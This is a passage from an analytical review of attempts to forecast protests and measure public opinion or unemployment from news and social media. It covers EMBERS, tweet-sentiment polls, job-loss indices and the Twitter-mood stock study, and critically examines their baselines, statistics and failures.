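IARPA set targets for the end of each programme year. The table gives each target with EMBERS's result after it.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Quality score (out of 4) | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
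| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |

EMBERS beat its targets for lead time, precision and probability every year. It missed the quality target every year, though by less each time, and missed the last recall target by 0.01. Between months 12 and 24, precision rose from 0.59 to 0.94 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65, which is consistent with EMBERS having become more selective about which warnings to send.

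EMBERS's probability scores are less impressive than they look, because giving every warning the same probability could have scored slightly better. The score for each warning is 1 − (o − p)², where p is the probability that EMBERS gave and o is 1 if the warning matched a protest and 0 if it didn't. Giving every warning a 50% probability would always score 0.75, enough to meet the targets for the first two years. In month 36, when 87% of warnings matched a protest, giving every warning 87% would have scored about 0.89, and EMBERS scored 0.88. The same calculation gives about 0.76 for month 12, when EMBERS scored 0.72, and 0.94 for month 24, when it scored 0.89. A forecaster would have had to know these match rates in advance, however, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS's warnings with higher probabilities did match protests more often.

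### Comparison with past rates

The team judged the quality scores against a simple model that sent warnings at the rate protests had occurred over the previous three months. This model resembled EMBERS's own past-rates model but did not filter for frequent combinations.

Under the lenient matching rules, EMBERS's quality score was about 0.4 points higher than the simple model's. The advantage rose to about 1.0 when the predicted and actual locations had to be within 300 km of each other. In June 2013, when Brazil had its largest protests in years, the advantage was nearly 0.5 in a test limited to unusually large increases in protests. In a quiet month such as November 2013, the simple model did about as well as EMBERS.

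In the month for which Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare the individual models, none had a higher average quality across all countries than the past-rates model, which scored 3.0. The expanding keyword search scored 2.97, the volume model 2.88 and the planned-protest model 2.76. The cascade model also scored 3.0, but it produced warnings only for Argentina and Venezuela. Twitter helped in countries where people used it a lot. In Brazil the keyword search scored 3.31 against 3.0 for past rates, and in Mexico 3.26 against 3.11. The averages cover only warnings that were matched to a protest, so they do not show how many protests each model would have predicted alone.

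Perfect scores are harder to get by luck, because the date, city, reason and type of protester all have to be right. From April to November 2013, EMBERS got almost twice as many perfect scores as the simple model. Muthiah and colleagues do not say how many warnings each sent, and a system that sends more will get more perfect scores by luck.

EMBERS had higher recall than the simple model on unexpected surges in protest. To identify these surges, a statistical procedure estimated how many protests to expect for each combination of country, type of protester and reason. It flagged 13 cases that were more than five standard deviations above the estimate, including Brazil in June 2013 and Venezuela in February 2014.

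A model that sends warnings at the average rate of the last three months sends too few to match each protest in a surge. A harder baseline would predict as many protests next week as this week. For flu, this kind of rule beat Google's estimates. The EMBERS papers do not include it, so it is unclear how much of EMBERS's advantage came from foreseeing surges and how much from reacting to them after they began.

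### Hits and misses

The Brazilian protests of June 2013 began over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais and grew into demonstrations by millions against corruption, public spending and police brutality. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that EMBERS had forecast both the rise and the fall in the number of protests. Two years later, Muthiah and colleagues specified that EMBERS had missed the initial increase but captured the protests' later growth to a much larger scale, their spread between cities and the involvement of the general population.

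The planned-protest model produced about 68% of the warnings in this period, which explains the pattern. No one had announced that a fare rise would set off a national movement, but once it had, organisers called each new march on Facebook and Twitter, and newspapers printed the details. On 27 June, a day after EMBERS sent a warning, about 5,000 people clashed with police near the stadium in Fortaleza during an international football tournament.

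EMBERS did better at the start of Venezuela's protests in early 2014. Students joined after an attempted rape on a campus in San Cristóbal, and EMBERS detected some of the first calls to protest in and around the city. It correctly predicted that students would take part and that the protests would turn violent, and its daily counts followed the February surge closely.

EMBERS's warning of a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February illustrates where such forecasts came from. The evidence attached to the warning included an article from the day before and a note that opposition supporters would march to the interior ministry on the 18th. The system had turned a public plan into a structured record, with one day's notice. It also attributed the protest to people in the business sector, although its own summary listed students and the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the main participants.

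EMBERS had mixed results in Mexico in the autumn of 2014, when protests followed the disappearance of 43 students after police opened fire on a group from Ayotzinapa. It forecast the rise in protests in early October about three days ahead, missed bursts on 13 and 22 October, and caught others on 29 October and in early November. Its largest miss came on 1 December, the anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration. EMBERS had predicted a nationwide protest for that day but not the cities where people would gather, so it forecast far too few protests. The software did not recognise "1D" in the organisers' hashtag, #1DMx, as a date.

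EMBERS detected the start of Brazil's protests against President Dilma Rousseff but missed their sudden growth in March 2015, when around a million people demanded her removal. A software change early that year caused the miss. The team had replaced the program that read dates in text, and the new one did not support Portuguese, so the developers translated its Spanish rules. The translations failed on ordinary phrases such as "catorze dias" (fourteen days), in a sentence announcing when protesters would return. The team later repaired the rules with the help of language experts.

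EMBERS forecast the start of a truckers' strike in Colombia in February 2015 but overestimated the number of protests on 11 and 12 February.

### Planned and spontaneous protests

Muthiah and colleagues sort protests by whether their cause and timing can be known beforehand. Unions, parties and student groups plan many of the largest ones. They have to publish a time and place to bring out thousands of people, and a program can extract these details from the announcement. Other protests recur on a schedule, such as the weekly gatherings of mothers in Argentina and Chile whose children disappeared under the dictatorships of the 1970s and 1980s. A model based on past protest rates can predict these without online data.

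Spontaneous protests are harder to forecast because they start when a new event sets off an old grievance. A video of police brutality or a sudden change of policy may trigger one, but most such incidents don't, and EMBERS had no reliable way to tell which would. The hardest to forecast are what the team calls "black swans", such as unrest after the sudden death of a leader, where neither the cause nor the timing can be seen in advance.

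The Brazilian protests of 2013 began spontaneously and continued through planned marches, so a system that reads announcements could forecast the later weeks but not the first. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) describes a similar result from a study by Weber and colleagues of Twitter in Egypt during the Arab Spring. An increase in posts that explicitly anticipated a protest helped predict protests, but the overall volume of political activity on social networks did not.

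HRL Laboratories, one of the rival teams, also searched for announcements in public posts to build its forecasts (Compton, Lee and colleagues, 2014, *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest*). An earlier version of the method looked for the name of a month next to a number, according to *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (Shukla and Sanghvi, 2025), so it would have missed dates such as "next Wednesday".

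### Social media against news

Muthiah and colleagues ran EMBERS without particular sources to see what each contributed. The table gives the percentage change in each measure compared with the full system.

| | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without news and blogs | −16.48% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Without social media | +8.42% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Removing social media data from EMBERS made its remaining warnings better and earlier, but the system then missed many more protests. Removing news and blogs cut the lead time by more than half. Muthiah and colleagues' explanation is that daily chatter happens on social media, while calls to protest often appear in, or reach, the traditional press. These results are surprising because people often describe EMBERS as predicting the future from Twitter.

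Precision cannot exceed 1, so a 79% gain is possible only if the full system started at 0.56 or lower, which is below its official result in all three years. The test must therefore have used a different period or configuration, perhaps one that sent out weak warnings instead of holding them back. Muthiah and colleagues don't give the starting values, so the directions of the changes are more useful than their sizes. The test also did not completely isolate social media, since the version without news and blogs could still use data such as exchange rates.

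IARPA came to see limits in public data. In its summary of a later programme, Mercury, it states that relevant data often arrive late, lack accuracy or are classified. It describes Mercury as an effort to forecast events from foreign communications that US intelligence had intercepted.

Muthiah and colleagues argue that a government warned of a grievance in time might address it, and the organisers might then call off the protest. MITRE would find no protest in the newspapers, and the warning would count as a false alarm. Muthiah and colleagues also acknowledge that governments, democratic or not, could use such forecasts against protesters.

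### Predicting news coverage

*Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data* (Kallus, 2014) includes the kind of baseline that the EMBERS papers lack. The data came from Recorded Future, a company that scanned more than 300,000 online sources in seven languages and extracted mentions of events, including expected future events. Kallus studied 18 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and predicted each day whether a "significant" protest would occur in the next three days.

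Protest in a country counted as significant when same-day mainstream coverage of it, averaged over three days, was at least 2.875 times the country's usual level. About 6% of three-day periods met this threshold. The prediction was therefore about news attention as much as crowds, and a large protest that journalists ignored would not count.

The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Its inputs were the last ten days of protest coverage, how violent its language was, and news and Twitter mentions of protests due in the next three days. Kallus trained the model on data from January 2011 to 5 March 2013 and tested it on data from 6 March to 10 July 2013.

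| | Protest periods caught | Quiet periods correctly called quiet | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 75.5% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Same as today | 27.0% | 93.7% | 60.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns, so predicting "no protest" every time would score only 50%. Forecasts using the online data did clearly better on this measure than forecasts that assumed tomorrow would be like today.

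A company deciding whether to close an office would also want to know how often a warning comes true. If 6% of the test periods were positive, as in the data overall, 60 of every 1,000 would contain a significant protest. The random forest would catch 45 of them and raise about 290 false alarms, so around 14% of its warnings would be correct. The same-as-today rule would catch only 16 and raise about 59 false alarms, so around 22% of its warnings would be correct. The random forest is better when it is essential not to miss a protest, and worse when false alarms are very disruptive.

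Balanced accuracy rose to 85.2% for 37 cities, but on a different task, because Kallus now measured significance on one scale for all cities. Cities that were often in the news therefore produced most of the positive cases, and Cairo alone accounted for 40% of them in the test period. A model can do well on such data partly by identifying the type of city. Kallus does not report how the same-as-today rule did for cities.

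The main case study was Egypt, where the army removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013. From 6 June onwards, the model consistently predicted significant protests for the days around 30 June. Opponents had long planned to demonstrate on 30 June, the anniversary of Morsi taking office, so the US Secretary of State was publicly asking for calm on those dates. From 10 June onwards, with one lapse, the model also predicted the smaller protests of 28 June, and on 28 June it predicted that unrest would last for weeks. It did not predict the coup. As with EMBERS, its clearest successes were predictions of protests that people had announced.

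### Forecasts since 2023

Virginia Tech's researchers received an award in August 2025 for the lasting influence of their 2014 paper. By then the project had extended its methods to mass migration, cyberattacks and traffic incidents, according to Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025). Few newer protest forecasts have had a comparable outside test.

The most thorough recent evaluation concerns roadblocks in Bolivia, a common form of protest there. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti forecast whether protesters would block any of six major routes on each of the next seven days. They used 386,884 news items and the national road authority's record of closures, but no social media. For each of 1,762 days from August 2021 to June 2026, they trained the models only on earlier data.

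The forecasts are scored by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen roadblock day a higher probability than a randomly chosen clear day (0.5 is guessing). One day ahead, a model combining news text with weekly and yearly patterns had an AUC of 0.677, while SARIMA, a standard time-series model that used only the record of past roadblocks, had 0.704. Seven days ahead, the combined model had 0.578 and SARIMA 0.606. A model using news text alone scored close to 0.5 at most forecast ranges.

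Adding news made the probabilities more accurate. One day ahead, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, the quantity that IARPA subtracted from 1, was 0.220 for the combined model and 0.247 for the seasonal model without news. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti present this as a 10.9% reduction. But roadblocks occurred on roughly 38% to 41% of days, and forecasting that long-run rate every day would have produced a gap of about 0.24. The seasonal model was therefore worse than a constant forecast, and the combined model improved on the constant by about 7% to 9%.

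As a warning system, the combined model flagged 78% of roadblock days, and 51% of its warnings were correct. Warning every day would have been correct about 40% of the time. The researchers chose the warning threshold on the test data, which inflates both of the model's figures. They published forecasts for 12 to 18 June 2026 that put the risk above 70% on two days when the seasonal model put it below 20%, but the article does not compare these forecasts with what happened.

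Other recent studies test less than their titles suggest. Shukla and Sanghvi collected 26,219 articles from Indian newspapers in early 2017 and built a program to find announcements of protests. It identified relevant articles with 85% precision and 69.5% recall. They never checked whether the announced protests took place, so these figures measure how well the program identifies relevant articles, not how well it forecasts protests.

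*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) modelled the uprising of July 2024 after it had happened. Its best model accounted for 64.6% of the variation in protest on days held back from training. The researchers raised that score from 60.6% by choosing the variables by hand, so the held-back days probably influenced the model. The model also predicted the next wave of an uprising that was already under way.

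*Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) illustrates the difficulty of predicting a first wave of unrest. It used a model in which each event raises the chance of others soon after. Tested on Bangladesh, the model could not anticipate the surge in riots during the 2015 political crisis because the previous year had been quiet, leaving no recent riots from which to predict more.

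### The youth protests of 2025

In September 2025 Nepal's government fell after less than a week of mass protest by young people. In Madagascar, three weeks of unrest ended with the army siding with the protesters and the president fleeing, and in Morocco mass protests resumed after a lull (RANE, *Worldwide Gen Z Protesters May Be Disappointed With Their Success*, 2025). No public forecast made before these protests seems to have given a date for them in any of the three countries. Consultancies and intelligence agencies may have sent private warnings, but outsiders cannot check the accuracy of those.

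Young Nepalis were sharing memes about government corruption in April 2025, but few people in Kathmandu's political circles paid attention, according to Global Voices' *The flashpoint generation* (2025). The memes showed a grievance months before the protests, but not when the protests would happen. The movement then organised within days on TikTok and Discord, a chat service built around separate servers, whereas EMBERS had drawn its social media data mainly from Twitter and Facebook. Moroccan activists took the idea for their own server, "Gen Z 212", from Nepal, according to S-RM's *Taking back tomorrow*. The protests in Nepal were therefore a possible warning for forecasters in Morocco, which a model trained only on Moroccan protests would have missed.

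Bloomberg Economics later applied machine learning to 22 million data points on youth protests and found that rising inequality, unemployment and corruption were strong predictors, according to Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*. These conditions change slowly. They can help rank countries by risk over a year or more but are almost the same the week before an uprising as the week it begins.

Some recent movements still announce their protests publicly. When young Italians protested in autumn 2026, the call spread openly on social media under the name *Italia in Piazza*, and participants moved to Telegram when an earlier chat group reached its membership limit, according to *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026), which reconstructs the network of chats after the event. A program like EMBERS's planned-protest model could probably have found the call, but it would still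 have had to estimate turnout.

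## Social media as a replacement for opinion polls

Forecasts of elections and protests can be checked against what happened, but estimates of public opinion, such as how many people feel optimistic about the economy, can be checked only against surveys. Surveys have errors of their own and are expensive. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, wrote that a telephone poll of 1,000 people easily costs tens of thousands of dollars, and tested whether tweets could supplement or replace such polls.

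### Positive and negative words about jobs

O'Connor and colleagues used a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 and two surveys of how Americans felt about the economy. For its Index of Consumer Sentiment, the University of Michigan asks several hundred people five questions each month about their own finances and the country's prospects. Gallup asked people every day to rate the economy and published three-day averages.

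The researchers took the tweets containing the word "jobs" and compared them with a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. A tweet with any positive word counted as positive and a tweet with any negative word as negative, so some tweets counted as both. Each day's score was a ratio:

sentiment = (positive tweets containing "jobs") ÷ (negative tweets containing "jobs")

A day with 300 positive and 150 negative tweets has a ratio of 2. The ratio fluctuated widely, sometimes reaching 10, so the researchers averaged it over the latest k days. A longer average removes more noise but responds more slowly to change, because the typical tweet in a 30-day window is two weeks old.

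The scoring was crude. The word list includes the noun "will" as a positive word, so the program counted thousands of tweets as positive because they contained the verb. O'Connor and colleagues expected such mistakes to cancel out over many tweets, but Gayo-Avello found that they did not when he checked the method against the votes that users declared in 2008.

The table shows how closely a 15-day average of the ratio followed the polls for different words.

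| Word in the tweets | Poll | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| jobs | Gallup's economic confidence index, 2008–09 | 0.73 |
| job | Gallup's economic confidence index, 2008–09 | 0.10 |
| economy | Gallup's economic confidence index, 2008–09 | 0.07 |
| obama | Approval of President Obama, 2009 | 0.73 |
| obama | Support for Obama in election polls, 2008 | −0.08 |

"Economy" is the most obvious search word for the subject, but tweets containing it showed almost no relationship with economic confidence. The researchers read some of these tweets but could not work out why. A study that used only this word would have concluded that tweets are unrelated to economic confidence.

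The researchers also averaged the tweets over other periods and shifted them backwards and forwards in time. With the best shift for each period, the correlation with Gallup's index rose from 0.72 for a 7-day average to 0.76 for 15 days and 0.79 for 30 days. With a 30-day average, the best correlation with the Michigan index was 0.64. Gallup's index, adjusted in the same way, had a correlation of 0.86 with Michigan's, so it was a much better guide to the Michigan index than the tweets were.

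### A forecast against the poll's own past

In a stricter test, O'Connor and colleagues then forecast Gallup's index 30 days ahead, each time fitting the model only to earlier data. Forecasts from tweets alone had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual index, slightly lower than the 0.804 from a simple baseline that used only the index's current value. Adding tweets to the baseline raised its correlation only to 0.810.

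The 0.775 depended partly on the polls themselves, because the model had a constant term that the researchers re-estimated for each forecast, and this term absorbed the poll's recent level. In 2008 and early 2009 the model gave the tweets a weight near zero, and sometimes a negative one, so its forecasts were close to the poll's own. The tweets became useful only from mid-2009, as confidence recovered. The researchers suggested that Twitter's early users were less typical of the population. Tweets per day grew fiftyfold over the two years.

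Despite these results, "From Tweets to Polls" concluded that simple text data could supplement or even replace polling. It became one of the most influential papers in the field, largely because of the 0.8 correlation it reported.

### The relation after 2009

In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021) tried to recover the relation through better filtering. Some of them had earlier found that it lasted through 2011. It was strongest for one of Michigan's five questions, which asks whether business conditions in the country will be good or bad over the next year. The correlation with answers to that question was 0.84 before 2012, but small and negative afterwards. The team suspected that advertisements and slang had obscured the relation.

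They first repeated the original analysis with 500 "jobs" tweets a day from a different archive. Using the same word list, a 30-day average and a 50-day shift, they got a correlation of 0.65 with the Michigan index, almost exactly the original figure.

A program then sorted the tweets into five groups. If tweets reflected how people felt about the economy, those about news and politics and those about people's own jobs should have matched the survey best. But their correlations with it were only 0.17 and −0.23 respectively. The best match, at 0.71, came from advertisements, most of them automatic posts from job sites. Job advertisements might conceivably reflect the number of vacancies, and so people's confidence, but Conrad and colleagues doubted this because the correlation changed so much with small changes in the method. It fell to −0.24 when they calculated the score differently.

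The choice of formula mattered almost as much for all the "jobs" tweets together.

| Formula for the daily score | Correlation with the Michigan index, 2008–09 |
|---|---|
| positive ÷ negative | 0.65 |
| positive ÷ (positive + negative) | 0.48 |
| (positive − negative) ÷ all tweets | 0.00 |

The first two formulas always rank days in the same order. A day with three positive tweets for every negative one scores 3 on the first and 0.75 on the second, and a day with nine scores 9 and 0.9. The formulas differ only in how widely they separate very positive days from moderately positive ones. With the same tweets and word list, this difference moved the correlation from 0.65 to 0.48.

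The team also calculated the correlation for each year. The table adds results for Vader and TextBlob, two programs that score each tweet's tone and account for negated phrases such as "not happy".

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Vader | −0.18 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
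| TextBlob | −0.45 | 0.39 | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.21 | 0.07 |

The relation was strong in 2009, absent in 2010 and back in 2011. If slow changes in Twitter had weakened it, it would probably have faded gradually. Conrad and colleagues concluded that there had probably never been a real relation, and that the one they found when they extended the analysis to 2011 was probably just as spurious.

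The correlation could more easily be a coincidence than the large number of days suggests. Economic confidence fell during 2008 and recovered during 2009, so two years of daily figures contain roughly one fall and one rise. Any other series that dips and recovers at about the same time will correlate highly with it, especially after a researcher has smoothed both and picked the time lag that fits best.

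To get around this problem, the team measured how often the two series moved in the same direction from one period to the next, whatever the size of the move. Chance alone would produce agreement half the time. The series agreed on 47% of days, in 52% of weeks and in 70% of months. The monthly figure represents 16 of 23 changes, and chance would produce at least that many about one time in 20. It fell to 61% when the team started each month on the 2nd instead of the 1st. Six sets of tweets and three starting days gave 18 monthly figures, and the other two that reached 70% came from irrelevant tweets and from the leftover group.

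The daily comparison is weaker evidence against the tweets than it seems. The Michigan survey interviews about 500 people a month, or 17 a day, so its daily score varies mostly by chance and no signal could follow it closely. The monthly comparison is fairer, but two years of monthly scores are too few for a firm answer.

### Agreement in turbulent periods

Correlations within single years have a similar weakness. If confidence hardly changes in a given year, the correlation mostly reflects noise in the two measures. Tweets might follow large changes in opinion but look useless the rest of the time.

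In *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018) compared "jobs" tweets with tracking surveys to learn under what conditions the two should agree. The tweets agreed best with people's views of how the national economy had recently changed, and less well with reports of their own finances or of the economy's current state. That fits a service on which people react to news. The agreement varied greatly over time and seemed to appear when the economy was volatile.

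The result most at odds with common assumptions was that agreement between tweets and surveys did not depend on how closely Twitter users resembled the population. Conrad and colleagues likewise reported that reweighting survey answers to match Twitter's users did not improve the relation. An unrepresentative sample may still be a serious problem for other uses of tweets.

If tweets follow confidence only in turbulent times, they could be useful in a crisis, which a forecaster can recognise from share prices or layoffs. If the match in 2009 was a coincidence, they won't help in the next crisis either. The early data can't show which explanation is right, because they cover only one financial crisis and the idea that volatility causes agreement came from those same years. A fair test would fix the keyword, formula, average and shift in advance and apply them to the next crisis.

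Conrad and colleagues also noted that people on Twitter choose their own subjects and write for an audience they imagine, which is a reason to expect little agreement with polls. In one study they cite, 41% of 3,379 tweets were about what the writer was doing or feeling at that moment and only 24% were opinions or complaints.

### Presidential approval

Political opinion should be easier to measure from tweets than opinion about the economy, because a tweet about a politician often makes clear which side the writer is on. In 2009, the sentiment ratio of tweets containing "obama" had a correlation of 0.73 with Obama's approval, but this is weak support. Both declined fairly steadily that year, and two series that both decline will correlate whatever the reason.

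During the 2008 campaign, the sentiment of "obama" tweets was unrelated to his standing in the polls, but the number of those tweets had a correlation of 0.79 with it. The number of "mccain" tweets also correlated with support for Obama, at 0.74. O'Connor and colleagues thought both names became more common when there was election news, and that most of the news that year happened to favour Obama.

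Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, chose presidential approval as a best case and devised a way to judge whether a correlation is impressive. They collected 1,000 tweets a day containing "Trump" from his inauguration in January 2017 to August 2019, scored their sentiment with Vader and compared it with FiveThirtyEight's average of approval polls. They tried averaging sentiment over every period from 1 to 45 days and shifting it by up to 30 days in either direction, and the highest correlation among the 2,745 combinations was 0.52.

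They then repeated the analysis with words unrelated to the president. From a random sample of 5,000 tweets a day, they took the 497 words and symbols that appeared every day, leaving out words like "the", and found the best average and shift for each. For 23 of them (4.6%), including "wanted", "enough", "walk" and the number 17, the tweets matched Trump's approval more closely than the tweets about Trump did.

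Only 4.6% of irrelevant words beat this result, and Ferg and colleagues allowed that there might be a weak signal. But when they repeated the exercise with different end dates, the share was generally between 5% and 10% for end dates from about mid-2018 onwards. They also cite similar evidence from the Netherlands, where social media messages containing the Dutch words for "the" or "a" tracked consumer confidence as well as messages about the economy did.

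### Do tweets move first?

The main reason to use tweets instead of a poll is speed, and O'Connor and colleagues thought tweets offered it. Tweet sentiment correlated more strongly with later polls than with earlier ones, so it looked like a leading indicator. For the Michigan index, the correlation was highest with tweets from 50 to 79 days before the poll date.

That lead is too long to be believable. People on Twitter hear about layoffs and share prices at about the same time as everyone else, so they might change their minds a few days before the public, but hardly two months. When Conrad and colleagues tried longer shifts, the correlation tended to keep rising up to 100 days, the longest they tried. They took this as another sign of coincidence. The forecasting test also counts against a real lead, since a series that moved a month ahead of the polls should have forecast the poll better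 than the poll's own current value did.

For Trump's approval, the tweets instead trailed the polls, and the best match came at a lag of 30 days. Both that lag and the 45-day average were the largest the researchers allowed, so larger values might have matched better.

How closely social media sentiment matched polls in the 2008 election depended on the dates compared. In an informal study that year, Lindsay found that changes in Facebook sentiment came before changes in one tracking poll between June and October, with a correlation of 0.57. O'Connor and colleagues found a weaker correlation for tweets over the same 100 days (0.44), and only with different time lags. The tweets did not match the 2008 election polls as a whole.

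Tweets respond quickly to events. Ferg and colleagues followed a fixed group of politically active users through the 2016 election and classified 489 as Democrats and 996 as Republicans based on the accounts they followed. Both groups tweeted most on the days around the debates and the election. Democrats were generally happier than Republicans before the vote, and this reversed the day after. Following the same people rules out the possibility that a change in mood only reflects a change in who is tweeting. But the researchers had expected a larger shift after such an important event, and the shift came when the result was already known.

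A sudden change in the sentiment of tweets does not necessarily reflect a change of opinion. According to Ferg and colleagues, *Who's Tweeting About the President* (Pasek, McClain and colleagues, 2020) found that the sentiment of tweets about Obama rose sharply on his birthday, which is not evidence that more people approved of his work. Beauchamp's model of the 2012 campaign avoided this problem, but it needed a steady supply of polls to do so and could not have replaced them.

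### Counting people who say they lost their job

Statements of fact may be easier to use than opinions. Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014), in *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, built an index from tweets in which people said they or someone else had lost a job, and used it to estimate new claims for unemployment benefit in the United States. The government publishes a weekly count of these claims, which has no sampling error.

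The team first used a computer to find phrases that rose and fell with unemployment, the method Google used to choose its flu searches. None of the 100 best-correlated phrases was plausibly connected to unemployment, so the team chose phrases themselves, such as "lost my job" and "laid off", and read samples to see how people used them. They dropped "let go", which had too many other meanings, and "lost my work", which mostly came from people with computer trouble. The final ten groups of phrases matched 2.4 million of 19.3 billion tweets from July 2011 to November 2013.

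They then turned the ten weekly counts into one number by principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the counts' shared variation. The weights were fairly even. Each week they estimated

new claims = a + b × (job-loss number) + error

from all the data so far, and used the result to estimate the current week's claims, several days before the official figure came out. Mentions of "unemployment" rose by about a third in weeks when the government published its monthly jobs report, so the team removed that effect first.

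At first the index tracked the general fall in unemployment claims and their jump after Hurricane Sandy in late 2012. In September 2013, official claims dropped because California's new computer system had delayed the paperwork, and the index rightly did not drop. The University of Michigan's *Twitter, Big Data, and Job Numbers* went further and said the index was more accurate than the government's figures whenever the two differed, but Antenucci and colleagues did not show that. The index also spiked in 2011 when claims did not, and there is no evidence that the claims were wrong that time.

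The tweets alone predicted claims less accurately than both the previous week's figure and the median forecast of about 50 economists, but they added some information to each. The gap between the tweet index and the economists' forecast explained 15% to 20% of the variation in the economists' errors. The index used only data available at the time, but the team estimated this share by fitting a regression to the same weeks, so it measures in-sample fit.

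The paper came out in March 2014. According to Conrad and colleagues, the index and the claims diverged from the middle of that year and still did not match as they once had when the team wrote several years later. Nobody seems to have published an explanation. Part of the early match came from both series drifting downwards over the same two years, which may have made the link look tighter than it was. Re-estimating the index every week did not prevent the divergence. Each estimate used data going back to July 2011, so by mid-2014 a new week was one of about 150 and could hardly change the weights. The list of phrases also stayed the same, although the way people talked about work may have changed.

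### Language models that read the posts

Newer work replaces the phrase list with a trained classifier. *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time with Twitter*, a Federal Reserve paper by Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues, used a neural network to identify tweets about losing a job. Their measure continued to track job loss through the 2020 pandemic recession, when unemployment claims figures were unreliable.

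*Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?* (Lee, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly, using tweets from 31.5 million American users. The team fine-tuned a language model of the BERT family, an earlier and smaller kind than today's chatbots, on 8,838 tweets that people had labelled. In each round, the labellers received the tweets the model was least sure about. The team compared this model with a list of 75 phrases based on Antenucci and colleagues'. In tests, both had a precision of 93%, but the language model had a recall of 77%, compared with 29% for the phrase list, because it also found tweets with slang and misspellings such as "needa job".

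For each week, the team calculated the share of active users who said they were unemployed, then reweighted it by age, sex and state to match the population, guessing age and sex partly from profile pictures. They added this share to a model that already included past claims and the economists' forecast, fitted the model to data from 2016 to 2019 and tested it on 2020 to 2022. Over the two weeks before each official release, the typical error fell by 28.5% with the phrase list and by 54.3% with the language model.

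Much of the gain came from weeks like 15 to 21 March 2020, when about 2.9 million people filed unemployment claims, roughly ten times as many as the week before. Two days before that week ended, the model without tweets estimated 0.33 million, the one with the phrase list 2.32 million and the one with the language model 2.66 million. The team used squared errors, which give such weeks a lot of weight, and a model trained on four calm years was certain to do badly in them. But the language model gave the best forecasts in each of the three years, and it still helped when the team added Google searches about unemployment to the baseline.

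Even the phrase list helped, which is striking given the Michigan index's failure. The Michigan index had to estimate the level of claims entirely from tweets, while Lee and colleagues' models started from the last official figure and used tweets only to estimate the change since then. Their study was also retrospective, so it did not test whether the models would keep working in public after their designers had finished. The Michigan index failed that test.

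Lee and colleagues suggest using the same method to measure opinions, such as support for candidates or expectations of inflation, but they did not try it. A tweet like "I just got laid off" reports what the government counts, whereas a complaint about prices doesn't state what inflation rate the person expects next year, so a model would have to guess the rate even if it interpreted the complaint correctly. The more immediate obstacle is Twitter's restrictions on data access, which the researchers acknowledge make it hard to run their method in real time.

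## Why accuracy falls outside the data a model was built on

Nobody seems to have explained why the University of Michigan's job-loss index stopped following unemployment claims, but the causes of many other failures are clearer. Some models were never as accurate as their designers reported, because information about the results had got into the model or the test. Others were accurate until the users, the platform or the events changed. Some outcomes depend so much on chance that even a perfect model would often be wrong.

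### Trying many models

A researcher who tries enough models will find one that fits by luck. The best-known example is *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010), which tested whether the mood of Twitter users predicted the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of the share prices of 30 large US companies. The researchers turned tweets from 2008 containing phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me" into seven daily measures of mood. One compared positive with negative words. The other six measured how calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy people sounded, using 964 terms that the team had derived from a psychological questionnaire.

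They first tested whether mood over the previous one to seven days helped to predict the next change in the index, beyond what the index's own recent changes predicted. Seven mood series and seven time spans make 49 tests. They counted a result as significant if luck would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time, so luck alone should produce about five significant results. They got seven, of which five were for calm, over spans of two to six days. These five tests overlap, because each longer span includes the days in the shorter ones.

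They then trained a neural network on data up to 28 November 2008 and had it predict whether the index would rise or fall on each of the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. They ran it with eight sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Days predicted correctly, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Past prices only | 11 |
| Past prices, positive against negative words | 11 |
| Past prices, calm | 13 |
| Past prices, calm, happy | 12 |
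| Past prices, calm, kind | 11 |
| Past prices, calm, alert | 9 |
| Past prices, calm, vital | 9 |
| Past prices, calm, sure | 7 |

The model with calm was right on 13 of 15 days, or 86.7%. (The abstract gives 87.6%, which no number of correct days out of 15 can produce.) The probability of getting 13 or more right by tossing a coin is 0.37%, but that figure applies only to a single model chosen in advance. If a team tried 50 models with no predictive power, the probability that at least one would do this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)⁵⁰, or about 17%.

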